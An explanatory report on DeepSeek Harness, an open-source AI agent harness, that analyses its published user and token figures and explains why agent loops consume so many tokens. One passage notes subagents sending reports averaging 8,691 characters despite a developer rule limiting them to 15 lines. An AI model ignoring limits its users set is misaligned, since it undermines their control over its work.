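# DeepSeek Harness and its 92 trillion tokens a day

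## What DeepSeek Harness is and what the company reported

DeepSeek Harness is free, open-source software that lets an AI model carry out long tasks on a person's computer, such as writing and testing code, analysing spreadsheets or drafting documents. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released it on August 13, 2026. The company said that by November 4, Harness had 1.54 million daily active users, who together used about 92 trillion tokens a day. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a word. The total is an average of about 60 million tokens per user per day.

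The Harness team published the figures in Chinese on the evening of November 5, and 刘 (2026) reported them that night for the business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token*. DeepSeek repeated them on X on November 8, which led to international coverage such as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026). This was the first time the company had released user data for the product, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million*. The count includes only people who use Harness through DeepSeek's paid "official API".

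### The terms, and one request

A language model takes in text and produces text. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and building the model beforehand is called training. The text sent to the model in a request consists of input tokens, and the text it generates in reply consists of output tokens, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. Programs send their requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software use another. DeepSeek's official API gives access to models running on DeepSeek's own service, and the company charges for it by the token.

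An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with little human input, calling tools such as a command line, a file reader or a web search and reading their results. A model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so it needs software that gives it the tools, records its work and sends it each new request. This software is called a harness, and DeepSeek used the generic term as its product's name.

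DeepSeek's product page shows the record of a very small job. In 23 words, the user asks the model to print a fixed phrase on the command line, read two files and reply with a single word. Harness adds a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) and a description of the workspace, the available skills and the state of the environment. All of this is input to the model. The model first outputs three tool calls, one to the command line and two to the file reader. Harness executes them, taking 34 milliseconds for the command-line call, and passes the results back to the model, which then replies with the one word. Even this job needs at least two rounds of inference, because the model can't finish until it has the results. A long task repeats this cycle many times.

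### The software

In August, DeepSeek released version 0.1 of DeepSeek Harness as a "developer preview" for people who build agent software. Its organising idea is that everything is a plugin, a separately installable piece of software that adds or replaces a function. A small core named Cordis loads and unloads plugins and tracks their dependencies. According to DeepSeek's launch page, plugins provide the rest: the connection to the model, the tools, the stored sessions, the sandboxes (closed-off areas where an agent can run code), the scheduling and the user interface. A developer can swap any of these in a configuration file without changing the source code. i-SCOOP noted at the launch that even the loop that repeatedly sends requests to the model can be replaced.

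Harness also keeps a log of everything that enters the model's context: system prompts, reasoning, tool calls and their results, and any text the software inserts. The log is append-only, meaning that Harness can add entries but does not delete them. A user can use the log to resume an interrupted task, branch off a second version of it, or replay it.

Harness can run an agent in four modes. Standard mode offers the full set of tools and suits most tasks. In Code mode, the model writes a short program that makes a series of tool calls, so it doesn't have to generate a new reply for each one. 机器之心's *DeepSeek Harness出桌面版了！*, an early hands-on account of the desktop app, recommends this mode for batch work. Minimal mode provides only a command line and a file editor, and DeepSeek intends it for testing models under bare conditions. Creator mode lets a user extend Harness itself by describing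 a new function in ordinary language, and the model writes the plugin. In DeepSeek's demonstration of Creator mode, the user asks for a floating countdown timer. The agent reads a guide to plugin development, inspects the running program, writes two files of 638 and 35 lines, installs the result, corrects a few lines and checks that the timer works, all in 5 minutes and 24 seconds. The November total is not broken down by mode or by how long each agent ran.

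In August a user had to install Node.js, a programming environment, and start Harness by typing a command. On September 29 DeepSeek released version 0.2, still a preview, with ordinary installers for macOS and Windows. 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness桌面端上线，梁文锋开送Token了* (2026) lists among the additions common office and programming functions ready from the start, a page for managing plugins, scheduled tasks, and a side panel for previewing files and reviewing the agent's code changes. A user signs in with a DeepSeek account or enters an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer to a model provider. For a limited time, eligible account holders who signed in to the desktop app could claim a trial credit of 6 yuan.

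The software is free. DeepSeek publishes it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, and users pay whichever company supplies the model. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, an entry in an index of coding agents, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as alternatives to DeepSeek, along with custom connections to other services. Someone who runs Harness on Anthropic's Claude therefore adds nothing to either of the November figures, the 1.54 million or the 92 trillion. The people DeepSeek does count mostly pay for tokens as they use them, which gives them more reason to watch their consumption than subscribers on a flat monthly fee would have.

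### How fast the number of users grew

DeepSeek gave user figures for three dates. Yicai Global reports them as daily averages over the weeks ending on those dates. The doubling time is the number of days between two figures, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor.

| Week ending | Daily active users | Growth since previous figure | Doubling time over the interval |
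|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | 271,000 | – | – |
| October 7 | 429,000 | 1.58 times | 10.6 days |
| November 4 | 1,540,000 | 3.59 times | 15.2 days |

Over the whole period the number of users multiplied by 5.68 in 35 days:

35 × 0.693 / 1.737 ≈ 14 days

So the user base doubled about every two weeks, somewhat faster at first and more slowly later. Chinese outlets disagree slightly about what the last figure represents. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness首次披露：日活用户超150万，一个月时间增超百万* presents 1.54 million as the count for November 4 alone and 271,000 as a seven-day average. If that is right, 38 days passed between the middle of the September week and November 4, and the doubling time rises to about 15 days. November 4 was also a Wednesday, when a tool for office work and programming probably has more users than on an average day of the week, so the true pace may have been slower still, but the difference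 is too small to matter much here.

The starting point matters more because DeepSeek released the desktop installers on the evening of September 29, so the week ending September 30 includes little more than one day of the desktop app. The 271,000 were therefore mostly people willing to start a program from the command line, and much of the later rise probably came from opening Harness to everyone else, with a free credit as encouragement. Since a product can do that only once, three data points after the release describe October well enough but are a poor basis for projecting a doubling every two weeks into the following months.

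Before the rise, on September 29, DeepSeek said that Harness ranked first among the coding agents its API customers used, both by daily users and by number of sessions, 智东西 reported. Public counts give a rough outside indication of its size. On GitHub, where DeepSeek hosts the code, the project collected 33,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) within hours of its release, according to i-SCOOP, and had 277,376 in Amplifying's snapshot from early November. Amplifying also records about 827,000 downloads in a week from npm, the public library from which the command-line version installs. Stars measure interest more than use, and the npm count excludes the desktop installers but includes automated downloads, so neither number can confirm 1.54 million daily users, though they make a following of that size plausible.

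### Plugins

DeepSeek also reported in the November post that there were about 35,000 third-party plugins and that around 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. The examples DeepSeek chose, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), include a workbench for video creators that handles scripts, cover images and storyboards, a tool that turns articles into web pages, and a reader for scientific papers with translation and notes. Another plugin shows the agent's context, which is all the text the model receives for one request, and how it changes while the agent works.

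"Made or installed" combines two very different activities. Installing a plugin takes little more than typing its name into the desktop app. Some coverage missed this distinction, including 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活154万、日均92万亿token，要靠插件生态叫板硅谷* (2026), which says 60% of users built a plugin themselves. The 35,000 figure also needs some caution, because Creator mode can produce a working plugin in minutes and, as Amplifying points out, community plugins vary in maturity and reliability.

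The share of users with plugins barely moved from September 29, when DeepSeek said that about 60% of Harness users on its API used third-party plugins. If the two percentages measure roughly the same thing, the number of daily users with a plugin rose from about 160,000 to more than 900,000 in five weeks, and the newcomers who arrived with the desktop app adopted plugins as readily as the developers before them. The 92 trillion tokens cover agent work in general, not only coding, because plugins such as a scientific reader or a video workbench send their text to the same models as programming tasks do.

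To encourage more plugins, DeepSeek plans an official marketplace and a support programme for plugin developers, with incentives that include grants of tokens. In early November it was still only collecting expressions of interest. The company says it wants Harness to be an operating system for the age of agents, with DeepSeek supplying the general functions and outside developers building the specialised ones.

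### Sixty million tokens per user

The figure that drew the most attention is a quotient:

92,000,000,000,000 tokens / 1,540,000 users ≈ 59.7 million tokens per user per day

DeepSeek published both the daily token total and the number of daily users, and several news organisations divided one by the other. *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (Zhang, 2026) gives roughly 60 million tokens per user per day as an estimate by the Global Times, the Chinese newspaper that ran the article. Rounding hardly affects the result, which stays between 59.2 and 60.3 million if the true total is between 91.5 and 92.5 trillion tokens and the true number of users is between 1.535 and 1.545 million. This is an average, and a minority of very heavy users could account for much of the usage.

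A common rule of thumb is that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so 60 million tokens are about 45 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need 125 days to read what the average Harness user's agents process in one day, which is about 690 tokens every second. Nobody can type or read that much, so nearly all of this text must pass between the software and the model without a person looking at it.

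DeepSeek's trial credit suggests that the company expects usage on this scale. 智东西 reports that the offer came with an estimate that 6 yuan (less than one US dollar) pays for about 122 million tokens. The estimate assumes the usual mix of tokens in an agent's work and the off-peak price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the company's models. At that rate, the average user in November would have used up the credit in two days.

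## What the 92 trillion figure counts, and how it compares

TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) mentions the restriction to the official API only for the number of users, but 凤凰网 states that it also applies to the 92 trillion tokens. Bloomberg describes the basis as users connecting to DeepSeek's own servers, the only traffic the company can measure directly.

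### Traffic outside the count

The count excludes people who use Harness with rival models such as Claude, as well as those who run it on a DeepSeek model that someone else hosts. DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download them and sell access. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and services, lists 14 outside providers of V4.1 Flash, including Together AI, Fireworks and CoreWeave. Switching takes little effort. Open Source For You's *DeepSeek Harness Adds 28+ LLMs Through Modellix Plugin* describes a plugin that connects Harness to more than 28 models through a single API key and includes free access to some open-source ones.

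DeepSeek has not estimated how much Harness use it misses in this way. The missing share may be modest for its own models, because other providers struggle to match its price for repeated input. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put DeepSeek's discount on such input at about 98% for V4 Flash, compared with the 90% that most of the industry offered. Agents repeat a lot of input, so their users gain more from the discount than most customers do.

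The count also leaves out all tokens DeepSeek processes for other software, including its own chatbot, products that businesses build on the API, and rival coding agents. DeepSeek's daily total is therefore larger than 92 trillion tokens by an unknown amount, and a hardware estimate based on the Harness figure covers only part of the work its chips do.

DeepSeek did not define a "user" either. If it counts accounts, a company whose 50 programmers share one account would appear as one very heavy user. Someone who opened the desktop app once to try the free credit would count as much as someone who ran agents all day.

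### Whether the total includes cached tokens

An agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and a provider can store its intermediate results for that text and reuse them. An input token whose results are reused is called a "cache hit". DeepSeek did not say in its November statement whether the 92 trillion tokens include cache hits, or how the total divides between input and output. The company must have these numbers, since it bills cache hits at a separate price.

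Daily traffic could be several times larger than 92 trillion tokens if that figure leaves out cache hits. To calculate an average price per token, Artificial Analysis assumes that seven of every ten tokens are cache hits, two are new input and one is output. If Harness traffic had that mix and DeepSeek counted all three, the 92 trillion would consist of about 64 trillion cache hits, 18 trillion new input tokens and 9 trillion output tokens. If the mix were the same but DeepSeek left out cache hits, the full total would be about 307 trillion tokens a day.

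DeepSeek's estimate of how far its trial credit goes suggests that it does count them, because the implied price per token is very low:

6 yuan / 122 million tokens ≈ 0.049 yuan, or about 0.7 US cents, per million tokens

The lowest price that Artificial Analysis lists for ordinary input from an outside provider of V4.1 Flash is 13 cents per million tokens, about 19 times as much. DeepSeek is unlikely to undercut the cheapest of 14 competitors by that much on text its model has to process from scratch, so its estimate makes sense only if most of the 122 million tokens are cache hits billed at the deep discount. If DeepSeek counts cache hits when it tells customers how far a credit will go, it probably counts them in its daily total too, though it has not confirmed this.

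A cache hit takes far less computation than a new token, so the token total alone gives only a loose idea of the computing behind it. 凤凰网, however, took the 60 million tokens per user as the first direct evidence of how much computing power agents need.

### A single day or a weekly average

The disagreement over whether the November 4 figure is a daily count or a weekly average probably comes from the wording of the announcement, which Yicai reported only as "as of November 4". Growth since the end of September is similar either way, at 5.1% a day if the figure is a weekly average and 4.7% if it is a single day's count. Tokens per user could change more if DeepSeek took one number from the day and the other from the week. The number of users rose by about 4.7% a day between October 7 and November 4, and at that rate a weekly average roughly matches the count on the week's middle day, three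 days before the end. If 1.54 million users is a weekly average, there were about 1.77 million on November 4 itself, and 92 trillion tokens that day would be 52 million per user. If instead 1.54 million is the single-day count and 92 trillion is the weekly average, the result is about 69 million. DeepSeek gave both numbers in one sentence with one date, so a mismatch is unlikely and 60 million remains the best estimate.

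### What outsiders can check

All of these figures come from DeepSeek, and Amplifying notes that nobody has audited them independently. Amplifying tries to measure coding agents by the public code they produce, but this does not work for Harness, which acts under the developer's own identity and leaves no mark on its output. Amplifying therefore relies on other evidence, including DeepSeek's announcement, to rank Harness 32nd of the 47 agents in its index.

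The public counters are of little help in measuring growth. Amplifying gives the same number of npm downloads for the latest week, the peak week and the four-week average, so it probably has only one reading. GitHub star counts are available over time, but they understate growth. Open Source For You reported that Harness collected nearly 200,000 stars within two weeks of its August release. It had about 277,000 in early November. Stars therefore rose by less than 40% in about ten weeks, while the number of daily users grew more than fivefold. Developers evidently starred the project when they heard of it, and most of the people who arrived with the desktop app did not.

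More useful outside evidence comes from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model processes. According to the Global Times, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, an October version of Flash, processed 33.6 trillion tokens there in the week of October 19–25 and 56 trillion in the week of November 2–8. That is a 67% increase in two weeks, or a doubling every 19 days, fairly close to the pace DeepSeek reported for Harness users. Some of the increase must come from developers switching from older models, as they do after any release. These figures, which DeepSeek does not control, still show that demand for one of its models rose quickly in the same weeks, but they cannot confirm the 92 trillion figure.

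### Whether one agent could write 60 million tokens

Simple arithmetic can also help show what kind of tokens these are. A model generates output one token at a time, each depending on those before it, which limits the speed of a single stream. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, an August article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, lists a speed of 78.1 tokens per second for DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813. Another August article from the company, *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, lists 122.7 for the smaller V4-Flash-0731. *Inside AI's Need for Speed*, from the same publisher, cites an Artificial Analysis measurement of 65 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's ordinary service. It also describes Ultrafast, a special tier running on chips made by Cerebras, which OpenAI advertises at up to 750 tokens per second.

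| Model and service | Output tokens per second | Output in 24 hours, one stream | Streams needed for 59.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 65 | 5.6 million | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | 78.1 | 6.7 million | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731 | 122.7 | 10.6 million | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 64.8 million | 0.9 |

A single stream from either DeepSeek model, running nonstop, would produce far fewer tokens in a day than the average user's daily total. Newer versions of Flash may run faster, but a single stream would have to produce about 690 tokens per second all day to match that total.

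Harness can start helper agents that work in parallel, so a user may well have several streams at once. But people do not usually keep an agent writing for 24 hours. If they did the work in eight hours, the average user would need 17 streams of Flash or 27 of Pro, all writing without a break, even to wait for a tool to finish. Some users may work that way, but 1.5 million people would hardly average that much.

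Even the mix that Artificial Analysis assumes, in which one token in ten is output, seems to overstate the share of output in Harness. At that share, the average user would get about 6 million output tokens a day, which would take 13.5 hours to generate in a single stream on Flash and 21 hours on Pro. At a 1% share, it would take 1.4 hours on Flash or 2.1 hours on Pro, which fits a working day much better. The share could be somewhat higher for people who run several agents at once.

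Input has no such speed limit, because the model can process many input tokens at once and the software can send them in bulk. Both V4 models accept up to 1 million tokens per request, so 60 full requests would reach the daily average, even if the model replied to each with one line. Almost all of the 92 trillion must therefore be input.

### The average and the typical user

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that the estimated use per person suggests a move from single questions and answers to long autonomous tasks, with the platform acting more like a "digital employee". This may be true of the people who generate most of the tokens, but an ordinary Harness user may use far fewer than the average of 60 million tokens.

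If 90% of users consumed 10 million tokens a day each, the other 10%, or 154,000 users, would have to consume about 507 million each to produce the same total, and would account for 85% of all tokens. A company running dozens of agents could consume that many in a day by sending about 5,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each. In this hypothetical example, the typical user consumes a sixth of the published average.

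At most one user in ten can consume ten times the average, because those users alone would then make up the whole total. By the same reasoning, the median user (the one in the middle when users are ranked by consumption) can use at most twice the average, or about 119 million tokens a day. The average sets no lower limit on the median, which could be a few hundred thousand tokens.

Usage is probably spread very unevenly across users, because Harness can run without anyone at the keyboard. Amplifying lists scheduled tasks, a mode without a user interface, and a toolkit for controlling the agent from Python programs. With these, a developer can start hundreds of jobs under one account, while someone trying out the desktop app may send a handful of requests and stop. Other providers have some very large customers. Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t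 daily tokens*, reports that 140 business clients of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud division, had each used more than a trillion tokens in total. The average Harness user, at 60 million tokens a day, would need about 46 years to use a trillion.

The distribution makes little difference to the hardware estimate, which starts from the total, but it matters a great deal for claims about how people work with agents or what would happen if ten times as many people used Harness. New users who resemble the lighter users would add far fewer than 60 million tokens each.

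### Other published totals

Several organisations publish token totals, but the totals cover different things and different periods. The table converts OpenRouter's weekly figures to daily averages. Cheng reports the total for Doubao, ByteDance's family of models. The national figure comes from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster.

| Count | Period | Tokens per day | Scope | Source of the count and treatment of cache hits |
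|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | November 4, 2026, or the week ending then | about 92 trillion | Harness users on DeepSeek's official API | DeepSeek; not stated |
| Doubao | March 2026, announced April 2 | more than 120 trillion | Use of Doubao models, with growth partly from video generation | Volcano Engine; not stated |
| All of China | March 2026 | 140 trillion | National daily average | National Data Bureau; not stated |
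| OpenRouter, all models | November 2–8, 2026 | 30 trillion | Requests through OpenRouter | OpenRouter rankings; not stated |
| OpenRouter, V4.1-Flash-1017 only | November 2–8, 2026 | 8 trillion | Requests for that model through OpenRouter | OpenRouter rankings; not stated |

The comparison with OpenRouter is the most reliable because the dates match and both totals come from software sending requests to language models. By these numbers, Harness users on DeepSeek's API consumed about three times as many tokens as all of OpenRouter's customers together, and more than eleven times as many as those customers sent through V4.1-Flash-1017. The ratio could be off by a large factor if only one of the two totals includes cache hits. It also covers only two channels for reaching models, not the whole market, since large customers often buy directly from model makers. OpenRouter's split by country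 is incomplete. Zhang reports 116 trillion tokens a week for Chinese models and 14 trillion for American ones, which leaves 80 trillion of the 210 trillion weekly total unassigned.

The Harness total is 77% of Doubao's 120 trillion tokens a day, but the Doubao figure is seven months older. Volcano Engine said in April that Doubao's use had doubled in three months. If that pace had continued, Doubao would have reached about 600 trillion tokens a day by early November, and the Harness total would have been about 15% of that. Nobody has confirmed that it continued. The two totals also cover different kinds of use. Cheng quotes Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, crediting Doubao's growth to video generation as well as agents, and video tokens are not comparable with the text an agent reads. Still, one agent product in November handled a daily volume of the same order as ByteDance's entire model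 family in March.

Harness's 92 trillion tokens a day is about 66% of the 140 trillion a day reported for all of China in March, but it is not a share of Chinese consumption, because Harness also has users outside China. The national total is also a poor benchmark for a single product because it is hard to reconcile with Doubao's. If both used the same counting rules, Doubao would have made up about 86% of the country's use, leaving 20 trillion tokens a day for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else. The National Data Bureau may count less of ByteDance's traffic than Volcano Engine does, or the two may treat cache hits or video differently.

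Each model family splits text into tokens differently, so the same document can add quite different amounts to two companies' totals. According to CGTN, Chinese text takes 11% to 64% more tokens than English on Claude and GPT models, but fewer than English on Qwen and DeepSeek models. Whether a company counts cache hits makes a larger difference, and would change its total by a factor of more than three at the mix Artificial Analysis assumes.

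Figures for rival office agents cover only the number of users. The research firm QuestMobile, whose September data Zhang cites, counted 32.4 million monthly users for Tencent's WorkBuddy, 9.8 million for Baidu Dazi, 7.9 million for Alibaba's Qwen Office and 2.0 million for ByteDance's Doubao Work. A monthly count includes everyone who opened the software at least once that month, so it is usually much higher than the average daily count. Harness's 1.54 million daily users could therefore correspond to several million monthly users, in the range of the Baidu and Alibaba products but probably well below WorkBuddy.

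## Why an agent uses so many tokens

A language model stores nothing between requests, so an agent's software has to resend the task's history at every step, and that history grows as the work goes on. After a few hundred steps, the software may have sent tens of millions of tokens, even though the task involved only a few hundred thousand tokens of unique text.

### One task, step by step

The cycle is much the same in every harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex puts general instructions in front of that request, along with a description of every tool the model may call, the rules on which folders it may change, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. This text and the request make up the starting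 context.

The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README file. Codex runs the command and adds the reasoning, the call and the file's contents to the end of the record. Then it sends the model the entire record, including the general instructions. The model's next tool calls may read some source code and then edit the README, and Codex sends everything again after each one. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, the next request contains the whole earlier exchange as well as the complaint.

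DeepSeek's service requires this repetition because its API is "stateless", according to the company's developer guide *Multi-round Conversation*. The server keeps no record of earlier requests, so the customer's software must send the history each time. OpenAI lets software refer back to an earlier response instead, but Codex does not use this option, partly because some customers do not let OpenAI store their data. The option mainly saves network traffic, since the model still needs the full history to continue the task.

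### How the total grows

Let s be the number of tokens in the starting context and g the number that each step adds, counting the model's reasoning, its tool call and the result. The first request contains s input tokens, the second s + g, the third s + 2g, and request number n contains s + (n − 1)g. The sum over n requests is:

total input = n·s + g·n(n − 1)/2

The first term is the starting context, sent n times. The second is everything the agent has added since, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

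Suppose a task starts with 20,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at each step and takes 200 steps. These values are illustrative, not measurements of Harness.

200 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (200 × 199 / 2) = 4,000,000 + 39,800,000 = 43.8 million input tokens

The last request contains 20,000 + 199 × 2,000 = 418,000 tokens, which is all the distinct text the model receives during the task. The agent sends each of those tokens about 105 times on average, so most of the total can be cheap cache hits.

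A chatbot also resends the conversation, but the conversation is short. With a starting context of 1,000 tokens and 600 more per turn for a question and its answer, a ten-turn chat needs:

10 × 1,000 + 600 × (10 × 9 / 2) = 37,000 input tokens

The agent task uses nearly 1,200 times as many tokens as the chat, but this compares a long task with a modest chat. Measured averages are much closer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that agents used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, as jimichanga (2026) notes in *多代理（multi-agent）分工*.

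The next table shows total input in millions of tokens for other values of n and g, with the starting context held at 20,000.

| Steps (n) | 1,000 tokens added per step | 2,000 added per step | 4,000 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.23 | 3.45 | 5.90 |
| 100 | 6.95 | 11.90 | 21.80 |
| 200 | 23.90 | 43.80 | 83.60 |
| 400 | 87.80 | 167.60 | – |

The last cell is empty because the record would reach 1.6 million tokens, and DeepSeek's V4 models accept at most 1 million. Going from 200 to 400 steps multiplies the total by 3.8, and doubling the text added at each step multiplies it by 1.9. Doubling the starting context adds only 9% to the total for the 200-step task.

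If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the average Harness user's 60 million tokens a day correspond to one task of about 235 steps, or to five tasks of 100 steps. Many other combinations would give the same total, and none requires an unusual amount of text. A person would have to hold about 1,600 ten-turn chats in a day to use as many tokens.

### What raises or lowers the total

Text that enters the record early uses many tokens over a task, because every later request includes it. Tool descriptions are in the record from the start. Rotifer, which makes a plugin for Harness, measured the descriptions of its ten tools at 6,736 bytes per request. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 1,700 tokens per request, or 340,000 over a 200-step task, even if the agent never uses the tools. Installing a dozen such plugins could double the starting context.

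Reasoning adds to the total first as output and then as input to later requests. DeepSeek's models reason by default. When a request includes tools, the software must send back all earlier reasoning or the API rejects the request, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. In conversations without tools, the API ignores reasoning from earlier turns. If 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step in the worked example are reasoning, the model writes 100,000 reasoning tokens in all, and resending them accounts for almost 10 million of the input tokens.

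Long files and logs are also sent again with every later request. A log of 50,000 characters is about 12,500 tokens, so if the agent reads it at step 10 of 200, the remaining 190 requests include about 2.4 million tokens of log. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, avoids this by saving any tool result above 50,000 characters to a file and keeping only the file's location and a preview of about 2 kilobytes in the context (finisky, *Context Compaction in Claude Code*). The agent can open the file if it needs more.

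Failed attempts stay in the record too, so an agent that succeeds on its third fix carries the two failed ones and their error messages for the rest of the task. Checking can also use many tokens even when nothing is wrong. *多代理的代價* (jimichanga, 2026) describes a small test in which a second copy of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answers to ten tasks and sent back any it rejected, for up to three rounds. On average over three runs, model calls rose from 10 to 24 and tokens from about 302,000 to 708,000. The score stayed at eight out of ten, and most of the answers the reviewer rejected were already right.

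By the formula, a main agent should save tokens by handing parts of a task to subagents, since each subagent starts with a short record. Four subagents that take 50 steps each use a total of 13.8 million input tokens, compared with 43.8 million for a single agent that takes all 200 steps. The saving shrinks if the subagents read the same files or repeat each other's work, and it disappears if each of them needs about 96 steps instead of 50. The main agent also uses tokens to brief the subagents and read their reports.

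That last part can be expensive. *Day 2｜十個 Agent，仍只有一個主控* (sepher, 2026) describes a developer's session in which the main agent accounted for 58.8% of the cost, more than all its subagents together, and read 71.5 million cached tokens. Its 140 shell commands produced only 111,000 characters of output. It also received 27 reports averaging 8,691 characters, although the developer's rules limited reports to 15 lines.

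Anthropic now advises developers to move the work of many subagents back into the main loop. 字母榜's *Kimi额度的问题，Anthropic找到了解决办法* (2026) reports that when Anthropic compared several companies' systems, a single agent often did better work at lower cost. It also reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival of DeepSeek, promised to cut unnecessary subagent calls after users of its K3.1 Pro model complained that their quotas ran out too fast. Subagents are still useful for work that divides cleanly, and they let one user finish more of it in an hour, which raises daily token use even when each task becomes cheaper.

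Scheduled runs raise token use without further effort from the user. DeepSeek's example, a report on the week's project notes every Friday at 17:00, adds very little. But at the values above, an agent that checks a project every 15 minutes and takes ten steps each time would use 290,000 input tokens per check, or 27.8 million a day, nearly half of what the average Harness user consumes.

The software usually stops the record from growing through compaction, which replaces most of the record with a summary once it passes a set length. Codex used to do this only when the user typed a command, but now does it automatically. It keeps one summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the user's latest messages, according to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026). It discards the model's earlier replies, the tool results and the contents of any files it has read.

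If the agent in the worked example compacted its record every 50 steps and continued each time from 30,000 tokens, the task would need about 15.7 million input tokens, including the requests that produce the summaries. That is 64% fewer than without compaction, and the total would rise in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. However, compaction loses detail, so the agent has to reread a file when it needs contents that the summary left out. Vaughan attributes the decline in quality over very long sessions to repeated compaction.

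In Harness's Code mode, the model writes a program that makes several tool calls, which reduces the number of steps. According to i-SCOOP, a sequence that would otherwise take five round trips takes one.

If the agent in the worked example combined every five steps into one program, it would send 40 requests instead of 200. Even if each program returned the full output of all five calls, adding 10,000 tokens per request, the total would fall from 43.8 million tokens to 8.6 million. If the programs filtered their results so that each request added only 2,000 tokens, the total would fall to 2.4 million. Few tasks would save that much overall, because the model can only combine steps it can plan in advance, and in debugging, for example, one result often determines what to try next.

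### Reading a table or querying it

In data analysis, token use depends heavily on how the agent works. Suppose a user wants to know which products lost sales this year, and the sales table has 10,000 rows of about 20 tokens each. If the agent reads the whole table into its context, it adds 200,000 tokens. If it then makes another 20 requests to compare products, draw a chart and write a summary, each request includes the table again, which adds up to 4 million tokens.

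The agent could instead look at the column names and the first few rows, then write a short program that adds up sales by product and year. Only the sample, the program and the totals enter the record. If they come to 1,000 tokens, they add 20,000 over the same 20 requests, plus perhaps another 20,000 for the extra step of looking at the sample. This is about 1% of what the first method uses, and the program's sums are more reliable than the model's own arithmetic. The difference grows with the size of the table. A table of 100,000 rows would not fit into the context, but the program could process it without using any more tokens.

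Code helps less when the table contains customers' comments and the user wants to know what the customers are unhappy about, because the model has to read the comments to judge them. It can still keep the comments out of the main record by giving them to a subagent in batches and taking back only the findings.

### Super-agents and the limit of human attention

Most agent work still begins with an instruction from a person, who then has to keep track of the work. The Harness team has observed that one person can usually follow only three to five active sessions at a time, according to 爱范儿's *DeepSeek 重磅发布全新 Agent 架构* (2026). On October 31, 2026, the team published a technical article on the Chinese messaging service WeChat about a design meant to get around this limit. The team calls the result a "super-agent", which stays online, keeps its context across sessions and works on several tasks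 at once.

*DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构* (李, 2026) describes the design's two layers in detail. A permanent session called the Router exchanges messages with people and assigns tasks but does none of the work, so a fairly light model is often enough. Each task goes to a separate session called a Worker, which has its own context, a full set of tools and usually the strongest model available. Workers can also create subagents. The user deals only with the Router and does not need to know how many sessions are running.

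The second change is that events can start the work. The system receives chat messages, emails, calendar reminders, comments on code and the results of automated tests. An ordinary program discards most of them by fixed rules, and a model decides whether the rest call for action. In one of DeepSeek's own chat groups, the super-agent follows a written policy that when someone mentions a bug, it silently tries to reproduce and fix it without being asked. If it finds a simple fix, it submits it for review. Otherwise it says nothing. *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek already uses an internal version every day to fix bugs, respond to code reviews and improve Harness itself.

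This makes token use depend less on human attention. Someone who keeps four agents busy for an eight-hour day gets 32 agent-hours. Four Workers running around the clock could do 96 a day, and 20 Workers could do 480, if there were enough events worth acting on. The user's computer doesn't have to stay on, because the loop can run in the cloud and wait for the machine to reconnect when it needs local files. Attempts that the system abandons also use tokens without taking any of the user's time.

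People still have to make decisions and approve results, so their attention limits how much finished work they can accept. It has much less effect on how much an agent reads and tries beforehand, which is limited more by money and the provider's capacity.

字母榜's *详解Super Agent* (2026) reports that DeepSeek acknowledges the design uses more tokens. Monitoring alone can use many tokens. APPSO's *刚刚，DeepSeek重磅发布全新Agent架构* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tested the design on a simulated stream of about 300 messages, of which about 20 were real requests for work, and ran each configuration five times. If a model with a 20,000-token context examined 300 messages one at a time, it would need at least 6 million input tokens to find the 20 or so requests.

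Several parts of the design therefore aim to save tokens. The Router handles accumulated messages together in a single request, which cut its time per decision from 6.4 to 1.6 seconds in the test. Later comments on a task go straight to the Worker in charge. When DeepSeek switched off this direct route, the Router made about 30% more decisions and cached tokens read rose from 23.2 to 31.8 million, 李 reports. The system also keeps long texts outside the context and gives the model a short extract with a way to read on. With all of these measures, half the tasks finished within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7, faster than a single session with subagents. The workload was synthetic and the environment simplified, so the times are weak evidence of how long ordinary office work would take.

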